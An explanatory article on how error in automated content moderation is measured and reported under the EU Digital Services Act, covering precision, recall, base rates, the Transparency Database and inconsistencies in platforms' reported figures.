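# What mandatory transparency data show about errors in automated content moderation

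## What platforms must publish, and what counts as an error

Content moderation means finding and acting on material that breaks the law or a platform's own rules. Large platforms host far more posts, videos, comments and product listings than their staff could review, so software does much of this work. It picks out suspect items and often removes them before any person has seen them. Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), formally Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, has required platforms to publish data about these decisions. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's database of legislation, lists the act as in force.

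Platforms publish several measures of error and have a good deal of freedom in how they calculate them, so no single figure in the data shows how often automated moderation is wrong. The error rate for the same software in the same week can be a fraction of a percent or more than 50 percent, depending on which mistakes are counted and who decides what was a mistake.

### How a decision comes about, and what it leaves on record

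A classifier is a program that has learned from past examples to sort items into kinds. It might give a comment under a video a harassment score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform sets a threshold for its harassment rule, and a score above it triggers an action such as removing the comment, ranking it lower in the feed or suspending the account. A platform can also use two thresholds. It then removes comments above the upper one immediately, sends those between the two to a human reviewer, and leaves the rest up unexamined. Some automated tools instead compare a file with a list of known illegal images, though somebody still has to decide how close a match must be.

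The company chooses the threshold, and an error figure applies to the classifier only at that threshold. A platform that sets the threshold at 0.9 will usually make fewer wrongful removals and miss more harassment than it would with the same classifier at 0.7.

If the platform removes the comment, Article 17 of the DSA, in the version the Council of the European Union issued shortly before signature, entitles the person who posted it to a statement of reasons. The statement must include what the platform did, the facts it relied on, the legal or contractual ground, and how to contest the decision. The platform must disclose any part software played, including whether software found the comment. Under Article 24(5), it must also send the statement, without personal data, to the European Commission for the public Transparency Database.

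The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, under Article 20. The platform may not decide the complaint by software alone; qualified staff must supervise the decision. Under Article 21, the author can also take the dispute to a certified, independent out-of-court body, which reviews the platform's decision but cannot impose a binding one.

Suppose instead that the comment is harassment and the classifier scores it too low. The platform imposes no restriction, so it does not have to send anyone a statement of reasons, and the database has no entry for the comment. The miss is discovered only if someone reports the comment, and the DSA's own reporting channel, in Article 16, covers only material that the person reporting it considers illegal. Most misses therefore leave no record, whereas a wrongful removal can leave a notice, a database entry and a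 complaint.

Besides these records of single decisions, the law requires totals. Under Article 15, providers must publish a transparency report at least once a year, with an exemption for small firms. Very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months. The reports cover complaints and how many led to a reversal, disputes before out-of-court bodies, and the use of automated means, the DSA's term for classifiers and other moderation software. Article 15(1)(e) requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" for those automated means. Very large platforms must break these indicators down "by each official language of the Member States" under Article 42(2)(c).

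The DSA's article of definitions does not define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out that accuracy in the literal sense is a poor measure when one kind of item vastly outnumbers the other, and that the law does not specify which data or correct answers platforms should use to measure it.

### Why 99% accuracy can mean very little

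An invented example shows the problem with literal accuracy. Out of 100,000 comments, 1,000 break a rule against harassment, and a classifier acts on 500.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier acts | 400 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 500 |
| Classifier does not act | 600 (false negatives) | 98,900 (true negatives) | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

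All the usual measures come from these cells:

- The base rate is the share of all comments that break the rule: 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%.
- Accuracy is the share of all comments that the classifier got right, whether by acting on a violation or by leaving a harmless comment alone: 99,300 of 100,000, or 99.3%.
- Precision is the share of the comments acted on that really broke the rule: 400 of 500, or 80%.
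- Recall is the share of the violations that the classifier caught: 400 of 1,000, or 40%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier acted on: 100 of 99,000, or about 0.1%.

This classifier is wrong in 0.7% of all cases. It removes only 0.1% of harmless comments, but 20% of its removals are mistakes, and it misses 60% of the harassment. A user whose comment has been removed cares about the 20%, and a user who is the target of abuse cares about the 60%. A company that wants a reassuring number could accurately report either the 0.7% or the 0.1%.

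A program that never acted on anything would be 99.0% accurate on the same comments, because 99,000 of them are harmless. This is the imbalance problem that Wei and colleagues referred to, and it can even give the worse system a higher accuracy score. Suppose the platform lowers its threshold, so that the classifier now catches 800 of the 1,000 violations but also removes 1,200 harmless comments. Recall doubles to 80% and precision falls to 40%. Accuracy is now 98.6%, lower than that of the program that does nothing. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed threat does compared with a wrongly deleted comment, but accuracy counts both errors equally.

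The base rate affects precision as well. In symbols, with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The classifier in the table has a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the same classifier were used on a forum where only one comment in a thousand is harassment, it would catch 40 violations among 100,000 comments and wrongly remove about 101 harmless comments. Its precision would drop from 80% to about 28%. Precision therefore cannot be compared between platforms or languages unless their base rates are roughly alike.

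Recall is harder to measure than precision. To estimate precision, a platform can have people check a sample of a few hundred removed items. To estimate recall, it also has to look for missed violations, which are scattered among everything it left up. In the example, there are 600 missed violations among 99,500 untouched comments, so reviewers who read 10,000 of those comments at random would find only about 60. The work grows quickly for rarer kinds of violation, which gives platforms a financial incentive to search somewhere more convenient, such as among user reports. But those reports include only what users noticed and chose to report.

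### Wrong by what standard

The table is based on the assumption that someone knows which 1,000 comments break the rule. In practice, at least three standards can be used to decide this, and they can give different answers for the same comment.

Moderation errors can be judged against the law. The DSA defines illegal content as any information that does not comply with EU law, or with the law of any member state if that law is itself compatible with EU law. A symbol banned in Germany can therefore be lawful elsewhere in the EU. Courts ultimately decide what is illegal, but they review only a tiny fraction of what platforms remove.

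Platforms mostly avoid deciding whether content is illegal and apply their own terms and conditions instead. These can forbid lawful nudity, spam or off-topic advertising, and a removal is correct by this standard if it fits the platform's rule. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. That does not mean that 99% of the restricted material was lawful, because the same content can break both the law and a platform's terms. A death threat normally does, and the platform can cite its own rule to avoid a legal analysis.

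Still, the 99% figure means that most published error figures can only concern platforms' private rules. If a platform narrows its definition of hateful conduct, some removals that were right last month would be mistakes this month, even if the classifier hasn't changed. Article 14 also obliges platforms to enforce their terms proportionately and with regard to users' fundamental rights, so a removal can match the wording of a rule and still fall short of that duty.

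Someone has to apply the law or the platform's terms to each comment, so in day-to-day measurement platforms usually have a human reviewer judge the item and score the classifier against that judgment. The resulting figure is the rate at which the classifier and the reviewer agree. If both misread sarcasm in the same way, the classifier's decision is counted as correct.

Reviewers' mistakes can distort measured recall much more than measured precision. Suppose reviewers recognise every real violation in the table but also mark 1% of the harmless comments as violations. That adds 990 false violations to the 1,000 real ones, so the classifier appears to have caught 401 out of 1,990. Its measured recall falls from 40% to about 20%, while its measured precision hardly changes. When violations are rare, measured recall may depend as much on the reviewers' accuracy as on the classifier's.

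The platform's decision on a complaint is also a second opinion, and a reversal does not always mean that the classifier misjudged the content. Article 20(4) requires the platform to reverse a decision if the content turns out to be neither illegal nor against the terms, or if the complainant's conduct did not warrant the measure. Someone who loses an account over one rude comment may get it back because the penalty was too heavy, even though the classifier was right that the comment broke the rule.

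### The common template

In the first years of the DSA, each platform used its own format, categories and reporting periods. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these with one template, which platforms have had to use for data from 1 July 2025 onwards. Very large platforms report on each half of the calendar year and have two months to publish. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the first reports using the template appeared in February 2026, and it lists August 2026 reports for most of the large platforms. Smaller providers report once a year, and 2026 is the first full year they must cover using the template.

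The template has a quantitative part in machine-readable tables and a qualitative part in free text. It uses the same content categories as the Transparency Database. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) presents the shared categories as a way to check the two sources against each other, for example by comparing the share of scam removals in each.

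The tables contain rows for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated means, each given as a number between 0 and 1. Platforms fill these in for all their automated moderation, for measures they took on their own initiative, and for notices they received. Trusted flaggers (organisations officially recognised for reporting illegal content) have separate rows. Very large platforms also fill in the figures for each of the 24 official EU languages. Under the instructions for mixed-language material, a German video with English subtitles counts as English if the offence is in the subtitles, counts under both languages if speech and subtitles offend equally, and is left out of the language figures if the offence is only in the images.

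Platforms must also give separate rows for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. This is probably the most useful requirement in the template, because a strong classifier can hide a weak one in a total. If a spam filter makes 990 removals with 99% precision and a hate-speech classifier makes 10 with 60% precision, the precision of all 1,000 removals is 98.6%, but the plain average of the two figures is 79.5%. The instructions contain no rule for combining classifiers, so a platform could defend either number as its total.

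Platforms must explain the indicators, including "the methodology used to calculate such indicators", in a free-text field of at most 5,000 characters. Where possible, they should also describe how error varies between groups, such as demographic categories, and they may add information on the accuracy of their human reviewers. In another field, they must report a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views. This comes close to a base rate, but it counts views rather than posts, so one viral video can weigh as much as thousands of posts that hardly anyone saw.

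The regulation does not specify a formula, a sampling method or a reference label. The missing formula matters least because precision and recall have standard definitions, but the other two can change a result substantially. In the table, 100 of the 500 removals were wrong. A platform that has reviewers check a random sample of them reports a precision of about 80%. Another platform counts a removal as wrong only if the user complained and won. If 20 users did, it reports 96%. Both figures go in the same cell, and readers can learn how they differ only from the free text, if the platform wrote it carefully.

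The instructions add to the uncertainty by calling for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". Read literally, this limits the measurement to the 500 removals. Within that group, accuracy and precision are the same number, 80%, and recall is always 100% because the group contains no violations that the classifier left up. The phrase may instead refer to the systems that remove content automatically, which would be the sensible reading. A platform that wants to report a meaningful recall has to read it that way and also measure content it didn't remove, but other platforms can still use the literal reading.

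The counts of automated decisions also have a gap. They have one row for measures processed only by software and another for measures processed without automated means. A comment that a classifier flagged and a moderator then deleted fits neither row, so platforms have to decide where to count it.

The tables for complaints cover removals, account suspensions, lost payments and refusals to act on a notice, and show, for each, how many decisions the platform upheld or reversed. They do not separate complaints about automated decisions from complaints about human ones, so a reversal rate taken from them mixes the mistakes of classifiers with those of moderators.

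## What a record in the Transparency Database shows and leaves out

The Transparency Database is the largest dataset the DSA has produced. In early September 2026, the European Commission counted 3.80 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, and 43% of them described fully automated decisions. Each record describes one restriction in some detail but does not show whether the restriction was a mistake.

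### One record, field by field

Take again the comment with a harassment score of 0.93, and suppose that the platform's software deletes it without human review. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields that the platform then has to fill in. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for this comment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content | At least one of four types required |
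| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions | Required |
| Rule and explanation | The harassment rule, and why the comment breaks it | Required for this ground |
| Category | Cyber violence | Required |
| Keyword | Cyber harassment | Optional |
| Content type | Text | Required |
| Content language | English | Optional |
| Content date | 3 March 2026 | Required |
| Application date (start of the restriction) | 3 March 2026 | Required |
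| Territorial scope | All EU countries | Required |
| Source | Platform's own initiative | Required |
| Automated detection | Yes | Required |
| Automated decision | Fully automated | Required |
| Facts and circumstances | Free text, up to 5,000 characters | Required |
| Platform's own identifier | A string of letters and digits | Required |

A record can include one or more of four types of restriction, which apply to visibility, payments, access to the service and the account. The platform gives as its ground either that the content was illegal or that it breached the platform's terms. If both were true, the platform can say so in an optional field.

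The platform chooses one of 16 categories for each record. The Commission revised the list on 1 July 2025 to match the new transparency reports and dropped the category for pornography and sexualised content. A platform that removes a nude photo may now file it under "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and only an optional keyword would show that nudity was the reason. The change makes it hard to compare category counts from before and after that date.

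The two dates show how long the comment was up before the platform acted. This does not work for accounts, as Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) pointed out in *The DSA Transparency Database*. When a platform suspends an account, the content date may be the day the user registered, so a five-year-old account looks like a post that stayed up for five years. The schema still has no content type for accounts, and platforms enter them as "other".

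Each record has two fields about automation. The platform uses one to state whether software found the item and the other to describe the decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. There is no field for the classifier's name, its score or the threshold.

The language field is optional, and only 3 of the 16 very large platforms that filed records in the first 100 days used it, according to Trujillo and colleagues. None of the three was a social media platform. Territorial scope is a poor substitute for language. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025), a study of 439 million records, found that platforms apply the vast majority of their decisions uniformly across the EU. Researchers therefore usually can't isolate decisions about, for example, posts in Hungarian.

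### Why the records cannot give an error rate

Calculating precision requires knowing which restrictions were right. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the database does not contain the moderated content, so outsiders cannot judge it for themselves. The record also lacks a reference label, a second judgment against which to score the classifier's. The explanation in the record is the platform's own account of why it acted, so every restriction in the database appears to be correct.

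A record also omits the outcome of any complaint. The Commission leaves out redress options because it considers them relevant only to the affected user, and the schema has no field for a platform to report that it later restored the comment.

In the invented example of 500 removals, the records of the 400 correct ones and the 100 mistakes would look the same. A change in the number of records over time also doesn't show whether precision has changed. Lowering the threshold in that example raises removals to 2,000 and halves precision to 40%. If the platform instead keeps the old threshold and receives four times as many comments of the same kind, it also files 2,000 records, but precision stays at 80%.

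The platform's own identifier means nothing to outsiders, but it could eventually help them because the platform should be able to use it to find the decision in its files. Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted researchers request data that platforms do not publish, and the Commission names it as the possible route to the content behind the records. Researchers could draw a random sample of records, obtain the content and have independent reviewers judge it. This would let them estimate precision but not recall.

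### The first studies

Researchers started to analyse the database within weeks of its launch in September 2023. Their figures are now out of date, but several of the problems they found remain.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, examined 156 million records from the database's first two months. TikTok filed 64% of them, and more than 350 times as many per user as X. Most of the decisions were automated, but X reported using no automation. X also gave illegality as the ground for every restriction, whereas each of the other platforms cited its own terms in more than 99% of cases.

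In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) compared the schema with the legal requirements of Article 17 and analysed 131 million records, including those of online shops and app stores. They found inconsistencies in the data and concluded that self-reporting limits how much transparency and legal certainty the database can provide.

The 2023 study by Trujillo and colleagues covered all 353 million records that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, and was the first to check them systematically against the platforms' transparency reports. The share of content TikTok removed automatically was 45% in its report but 95% in the database. X reported 2.05 million actions but filed only 466,000 records. It also reported that software had carried out 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of those on accounts, yet it marked every record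 in the database as manual.

Differences in timing may explain some of these gaps. TikTok's report covered only September 2023, and the database opened on the 25th of that month, so the two figures cover largely different weeks. X's report covered 54 days that only partly overlapped with the study period. But timing cannot explain why X had no automated records at all.

Two later studies used the June 2024 European Parliament election to test whether the database could reveal a change in moderation. In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) collected 1.58 billion records from the same eight platforms for March to October 2024. They found no clear shift in the number of restrictions or in how quickly platforms acted. They could recognise only one spike as related to the election, and only because LinkedIn had filed the restrictions under a specific category,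 harm to civic discourse or elections. That spike occurred on 11 September, when LinkedIn acted on a batch of comments that were about 45 days old.

TikTok's spike in account suspensions on 10 May 2024 was more typical. The platform gave only a generic reason, so the records would look the same whether it had suspended a real wave of spam accounts or a faulty classifier had flagged legitimate ones.

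Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed the same records with more elaborate statistics and again found no meaningful change around the election. They also found dates on which the number of restrictions shifted at several platforms at once, and suggested causes such as new EU sanctions on Belarus. The evidence for these causes is weak, because the researchers looked for events only after finding the dates and had no content to test the connection. They are more careful about their main result, noting that platforms may have taken election measures that produce no extra statements of reasons, or that the categories may be too coarse to show a change.

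Data quality hardly improved in the first year. On average, platforms put 42.68% of their restrictions in the catch-all category "scope of platform service" in the first 100 days of the study period, and 41.04% in the last 100 days. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn left every optional field empty. On 10 May 2024, TikTok also filed more than 12,000 records that dated the restriction earlier than the content. These were only about 0.1% of its records for that day, but a simple automatic check would have caught them.

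### Records against reports

The common template for transparency reports now allows a much stricter comparison. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first of these reports with all 630 million records that the eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025.

They first counted the measures that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms. For most platforms, these make up nearly all records.

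| Platform | Database (millions) | Report (millions) | Report divided by database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.9 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.1 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.1 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 | about 180 |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 | 48.25 | 1.0 |
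| X | none | 20.87 | – |

The database includes all of YouTube's decisions about ads but almost none of its decisions about users' videos and comments, so a study of YouTube based on it would be a study of ad moderation. TikTok has the largest gap in absolute terms, at about 90 million decisions, although its ratio looks modest.

According to the paper, the two counts should in principle match. But Article 17(2) of the DSA exempts platforms from sending a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which includes a good deal of spam. This exemption might explain part of the gap at platforms that delete many spam comments or fake accounts. It would also mean the database lacks a kind of decision that platforms tend to automate heavily.

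Wrong labels explain some of the remaining gap between the database and the platforms' reports. Snapchat attributed 1.76 million records to notices of illegal content under Article 16 but counted only 2,961 such actions in its report. Even if all 1.76 million were own-initiative measures, Snapchat's own-initiative total in the database would rise only to about 2.4 million, compared with 19.79 million in its report. YouTube and X, by contrast, filed fewer records of actions based on notices than they reported. YouTube reported 418,761 such actions and filed 210,933 records, while X reported 388,095 and filed none.

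The two sources also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports, but their parent company, Meta, marked no records as fully automated. The dispute seems to be mostly about what counts as "partially" automated. In its 2023 reports, Meta explained that software removes posts when its confidence is high enough, and that human reviewers assess the software's accuracy. Trujillo and colleagues objected in their 2023 study that no human takes part in the removal itself, so at least some of these decisions should count as fully automated. In the 2026 comparison, Facebook's records roughly matched its report when partial and full automation were counted together.

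That reading does not fit X, which marked almost all of its roughly 220,000 records as entirely manual, although its report for the same months includes accuracy figures for its automated moderation. For YouTube's ads, the report and the records agree almost exactly on the number of decisions, but the automated shares differ about as much as 50% and nearly 100% do on the scale used for the comparison. LinkedIn and Pinterest also reported far more automation than their records show.

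Article 24(5) requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat generally did so on the day of the decision and YouTube a day later. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year, and its median delay was 17.6 days. Pinterest stopped filing for 16 days in October and then caught up. X filed almost nothing in the first 56 days, and its median delay over the whole period was 30.9 days. Late filing pushes some decisions into the next half-year, but a delay of two or three weeks is too short to explain why a third of TikTok's reported decisions are missing.

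The authors also rated both sources on a scale from 1 to 5. X received 1.00 for its database records and 4.67 for its report, the same report score as Facebook. The weights behind these scores are a matter of judgment, but the gap is large enough to support the authors' suspicion that separate teams at X handle the two duties. Across the eight platforms, they found the database generally less complete and less consistent than the reports. They recommend clearer definitions of the automation labels, separate entries for accounts and content, and automatic checks of reports before publication. These changes would make the two sources easier to reconcile, but they would not add the moderated content or a second judgment on it.

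### What the records can still support

The records can show how much of its moderation a platform says it automates. Researchers can calculate this share with a short query through the European Commission's *Research API*, which covers the last six months. The shares are most reliable for tracking one platform over time, provided that the platform has not changed how it fills in the fields. Totals across platforms depend heavily on which platforms file the most records and how they interpret the labels. In the first 100 days, Google Shopping filed 67.8% of all records, so figures for the whole database were of little use for studying social media. In the second half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram filed 237 million of the eight social platforms' 630 million records. Meta's interpretation of "partially" could therefore change the eight platforms' combined share of fully automated decisions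 by up to 38 percentage points.

The records can also show how quickly platforms act, at least on posts as opposed to accounts. In the first 100 days, TikTok made 89% of its decisions on the day the content appeared, while Pinterest made 71% of its decisions more than 30 days later. Pinterest's median delay reached 372 days by the second half of 2025. *Trading nuance for scale* also found that automation and speed were strongly correlated.

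Long delays between posting and removal are the closest thing in the database to evidence about recall. If a platform removes a post a year after it appeared, its systems may have missed a violation for that long. The platform may also have changed its rules or scanned old material with a new classifier, so a long delay warrants investigation but does not prove a failure.

Finally, researchers can test whether the records are plausible. X claims to moderate by hand, which is plausible on volume alone, since 220,000 records in half a year come to about 1,200 a day. But X also says that notices prompted its decisions, and it dates practically every decision to the day the content was created. Someone would have had to report each item, and a moderator would have had to review it, that same day. X's software may copy one date into both fields, in which case the dates can't show how quickly X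 acts.

YouTube recorded 732,400 decisions for 5 October 2023, against a daily median of 112,800, and almost all of them disabled ads without automation. This is not necessarily an error, although Trujillo and colleagues called it implausible. One manual decision against an advertiser could disable thousands of ads at once, and YouTube might then file a separate record for each ad. The number of records may therefore exceed the number of judgments, which is another reason not to use it as the denominator of an error rate.

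Some of these checks will soon be harder to repeat. The Commission offers the daily files for download for 540 days and then moves them to internal storage, so the files from July 2025, the first month covered by the common template, will start to disappear from the public site in late December 2026.

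## Accuracy, precision and recall as platforms report them

The Transparency Database has no field for a second opinion on a decision. Transparency reports supply one indirectly, because a platform cannot fill in the rows for accuracy, precision and recall without comparing its software's decisions with some other judgment. In their 2026 comparison, Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures that eight social media platforms entered in the first reports on the common template, for the second half of 2025:

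| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube, ads | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 |

If the reported figures are taken at face value, X's software is almost perfect and Facebook's finds about half of the violations. YouTube's finds almost no violations in users' videos and comments but almost all of those in ads. Facebook can report an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52 because accuracy is always high when violations are rare and the software takes no action on most posts.

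Recall ranges from 0.15% to 99.96%. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in what each platform tested and what it counted as a mistake, because the range is too wide for classifier quality alone to explain.

TikTok reported in August 2026 that it had made around 104 million removals in the first half of the year, 94.1% of them automated, according to Social Media Today (2026). The table above covers the second half of 2025 because Trujillo and colleagues compared all eight platforms for that period.

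### How platforms measured error before the template

Until mid-2025, each company chose its own indicator. Three documents covering the first half of that year show how much these indicators differed: Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) and TikTok's company announcement *Digital Services Act* (2025).

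| Service | What the company published | Result | How it identified errors or violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Automated actions later reversed | 4.1% | Restorations up to the end of July 2025 |
| TikTok | "Accuracy rate" of its moderation systems | 99.2% | No explanation in the announcement |
| Google ads | Automated decisions overturned | 0.17% | Later human review |
| Google Search, web spam | "Typical" precision | About 99% | No explanation |
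| Google Maps | Correct automated decisions | 88% | Human check of a random sample |
| Google Play, apps | Automated actions reversed | Below 1% | Successful appeals |
| Google Shopping | Moderation actions overturned | Below 0.05% | Appeals |
| YouTube | Share of views that went to violating videos | 0.14–0.15% (second quarter) | Human check of sampled views |

Meta called its indicator the automation overturn rate. It counts an automated decision as an error if Meta later restored what had been removed. Meta described the rate as only "directionally approximate", because some restorations do not correct an error and some errors never lead to a restoration. Meta also stopped counting restorations one month after the half-year ended. Users have at least six months to complain, so the rate leaves out late reversals of decisions made in May or June.

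An overall rate also depends on the mix of items it covers. Meta's rates for individual languages, which cover ordinary Facebook posts, were all higher than the overall 4.1%, probably because the overall rate includes accounts. In those six months, Meta's software closed 105 million Facebook accounts in the EU and removed 19 million ordinary posts, so a combined rate would mostly reflect account closures.

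Meta has better evidence than the overturn rate it published. Before it launches a new classifier, it has the software log what it would have done, and human reviewers check those decisions against current content. After launch, it audits random samples of decisions. Meta published the overturn rate because it applies to all its automated tools, including simple limits on how fast an account can post.

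The first figures on the common template may still rely partly on this method. Facebook's new precision of 0.96 equals one minus the old overturn rate, to two decimal places, and Instagram's is 0.97. The match does not prove that Meta still uses restorations. If it does, wrongful removals that nobody contested and Meta did not notice are not counted as errors in its precision figures. Restorations contain no information about violations that the software missed, so Meta must have looked for those separately to calculate the recall of 0.52.

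Google used several methods in one document. For Maps, people evaluated a random sample of all user contributions, including those the software had left alone, so the 88% accuracy figure reflects both wrongful removals and missed violations. This method is the most demanding in the table and produced the lowest score. Google also gave a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 92%, which implies a sample of only about 130 contributions if it was a simple random sample. If fewer than 12% of contributions broke the rules, software that accepted everything would have been more accurate.

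Google Shopping's published error rate is based on appeals instead of such a check. Advertisers and merchants appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions, and Google overturned 71% of the appeals it closed. The published error rate was still below 0.05%, because Google counted every action without an appeal as correct.

YouTube's indicator, the violative view rate, was the share of views that went to videos that broke its rules, excluding spam, in a sample that reviewers judged. It was not an error rate for software, because it can rise when the software gets worse or when people upload more forbidden material, and wrongful removals do not affect it.

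In the first half of 2025, Google overturned 0.17% of its automated decisions on ads from EU advertisers. In the second half, it reported a precision of 0.9627 for ads on YouTube, which means that 3.7% of actions were wrong, about 22 times the earlier rate. The comparison is rough because the two sets of ads overlap only partly, but a change in what counts as an error is a likelier explanation for the increase than a sudden drop in quality.

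The error rate implied by TikTok's figures also tripled when the template was introduced, from 0.8% to 2.4%. TikTok had claimed 99.12% accuracy for the second half of 2024 and 99.2% for the first half of 2025. For the second half of 2025, it said that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions had been "confirmed as correct", as quoted by Social Media Today.

But the type of material removed had also changed. TikTok's removals rose from 27.8 million to 112 million in half a year, and Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the new total includes comments for the first time. If removals of everything else stayed level, comments made up about three quarters of the total, so the 97.6% figure applies mainly to comments.

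### A consistency test

If a platform calculated accuracy, precision and recall from the same set of items, the three figures also determine what share of those items broke the rules. Neither the platforms nor Trujillo and colleagues published these shares, so the ones below are calculated from the reported figures.

If one upload in a hundred broke a rule, software with the precision and recall TikTok reports would be 99.9% accurate, because it would correctly leave almost all the harmless uploads alone. TikTok reports an accuracy of 91.8%, so the share of harmless items in its test set must have been far below 99%.

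The exact share follows in three steps. Let *a* be accuracy, *p* precision, *r* recall and *v* the share of tested items that break the rules. The software misses *v*(1 − *r*) of all items. It correctly acts on *vr*, and for every correct action it takes (1 − *p*)/*p* wrong ones, so its wrongful actions make up *vr*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Misses and wrongful actions together are all its mistakes, 1 − *a*, which gives:

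*v* = (1 − *a*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*]

For TikTok, that is 0.082 / (0.062 + 0.023), or 96%.

| Platform | Implied share of violating items (own calculation) | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Below about 1% | 0.52 |
| YouTube, user content | 1.1% | 0.0015 |
| Instagram | Below about 1.7% | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 7% | 0.87 |
| YouTube, ads | 59% | 0.9996 |
| Pinterest | 74% | 0.93 |
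| X | 75% | 0.9865 |
| TikTok | 96% | 0.938 |
| Snapchat | 145%, which is impossible | 0.95 |

Rounding makes some of these shares imprecise. Meta seems to round to two decimals, so its accuracy of 1.00 could be anything from 0.995 upwards, which gives only an upper limit for its share. LinkedIn's share could be from 3% to 11%, and Pinterest's from 63% to 86%. Even so, Facebook's figures fit a sample of ordinary posts, whereas TikTok's fit one made up almost entirely of violations.

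Ordinary TikTok uploads are very different from the test set, which contains few harmless items. Worldwide, the platform removed about 0.5% of uploaded videos in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reported figures also imply that the software acted on roughly 60% of the harmless items in the test set. Rounding makes that number very uncertain, but the lowest value compatible with the figures is still around 40%. If the software acted on harmless ordinary uploads at either rate, it would remove a large share of TikTok's videos.

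Recall is also higher where the implied share is higher. Every platform with a share below 10% reports recall below 0.9, and every platform with a share above 50% reports at least 0.93. One possible reason is that some platforms test only on items that had already attracted suspicion.

The invented harassment classifier from earlier illustrates the effect. It removed 500 comments, 400 of them correctly, and missed 600 violations. If users reported 30 of the missed violations and the platform tested only on the 500 removals and the 30 reports, violations would make up 81% of the test set. Measured recall would be 400 out of 430, or 93%, while true recall is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%.

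A platform that searches ordinary posts for violations will find some that neither its software nor its users noticed, which lowers its recall. Facebook's recall of 0.52 may therefore be more informative than TikTok's 0.938, even though it looks much worse.

High precision calls for the same caution, because it depends on how many of the tested items break the rules. X's figures imply that its software acted on about 0.6% of the harmless items tested. X reported 99.8% precision on a set with 75% violations, but with the same recall and the same rate of wrongful action, precision would be only about 63% on posts of which 1% break the rules. Comparing X's 0.998 with YouTube's 0.8635 therefore doesn't show which software makes fewer wrongful removals. The 63% is not an estimate of how X's software performs on the live platform. Harmless items in a test set full of suspicious material are probably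 harder to judge than ordinary posts, so the software might wrongly act on a smaller share of ordinary posts.

The European Commission presents the template as a way to compare platforms and gives the volume of their moderation decisions as an example. Volumes at least have a common unit, although platforms report them inconsistently too. In a ranking by recall, the top places would mostly go to the platforms with the most one-sided test sets.

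The formula assumes one set of items, but a platform may average over several classifiers. Suppose one classifier has a precision and recall of 99% on a set where 50% of items are violations, and another has a precision of 60% and a recall of 40% on a set where 1% are. If the platform reports the plain average of each measure, the formula gives a violating share of about 2%, which matches neither set. The shares in the table could be misleading in this way. Even so, they would show that the platforms' figures can't be compared without knowing how each company averaged.

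### Snapchat's impossible combination

Averaging does not explain the inconsistency in Snapchat's figures. Snapchat reported an accuracy of 0.84, a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95. On a single set of items, that precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least about 0.90. The minimum occurs when the set contains no harmless items that the software correctly left alone.

A second, slightly looser limit also holds for averages. At Snapchat, wrongful actions make up 6% of the items acted on, so they can be at most 6% of all items. Misses make up 5% of violations, so they can be at most 5% of all items. Mistakes therefore can't exceed 11% of the total, and accuracy must be at least 0.89. This limit holds for each classifier, so it also holds for their average, provided that the platform weights the classifiers in the same way for all three measures. Rounding lowers the limit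 only to 0.88.

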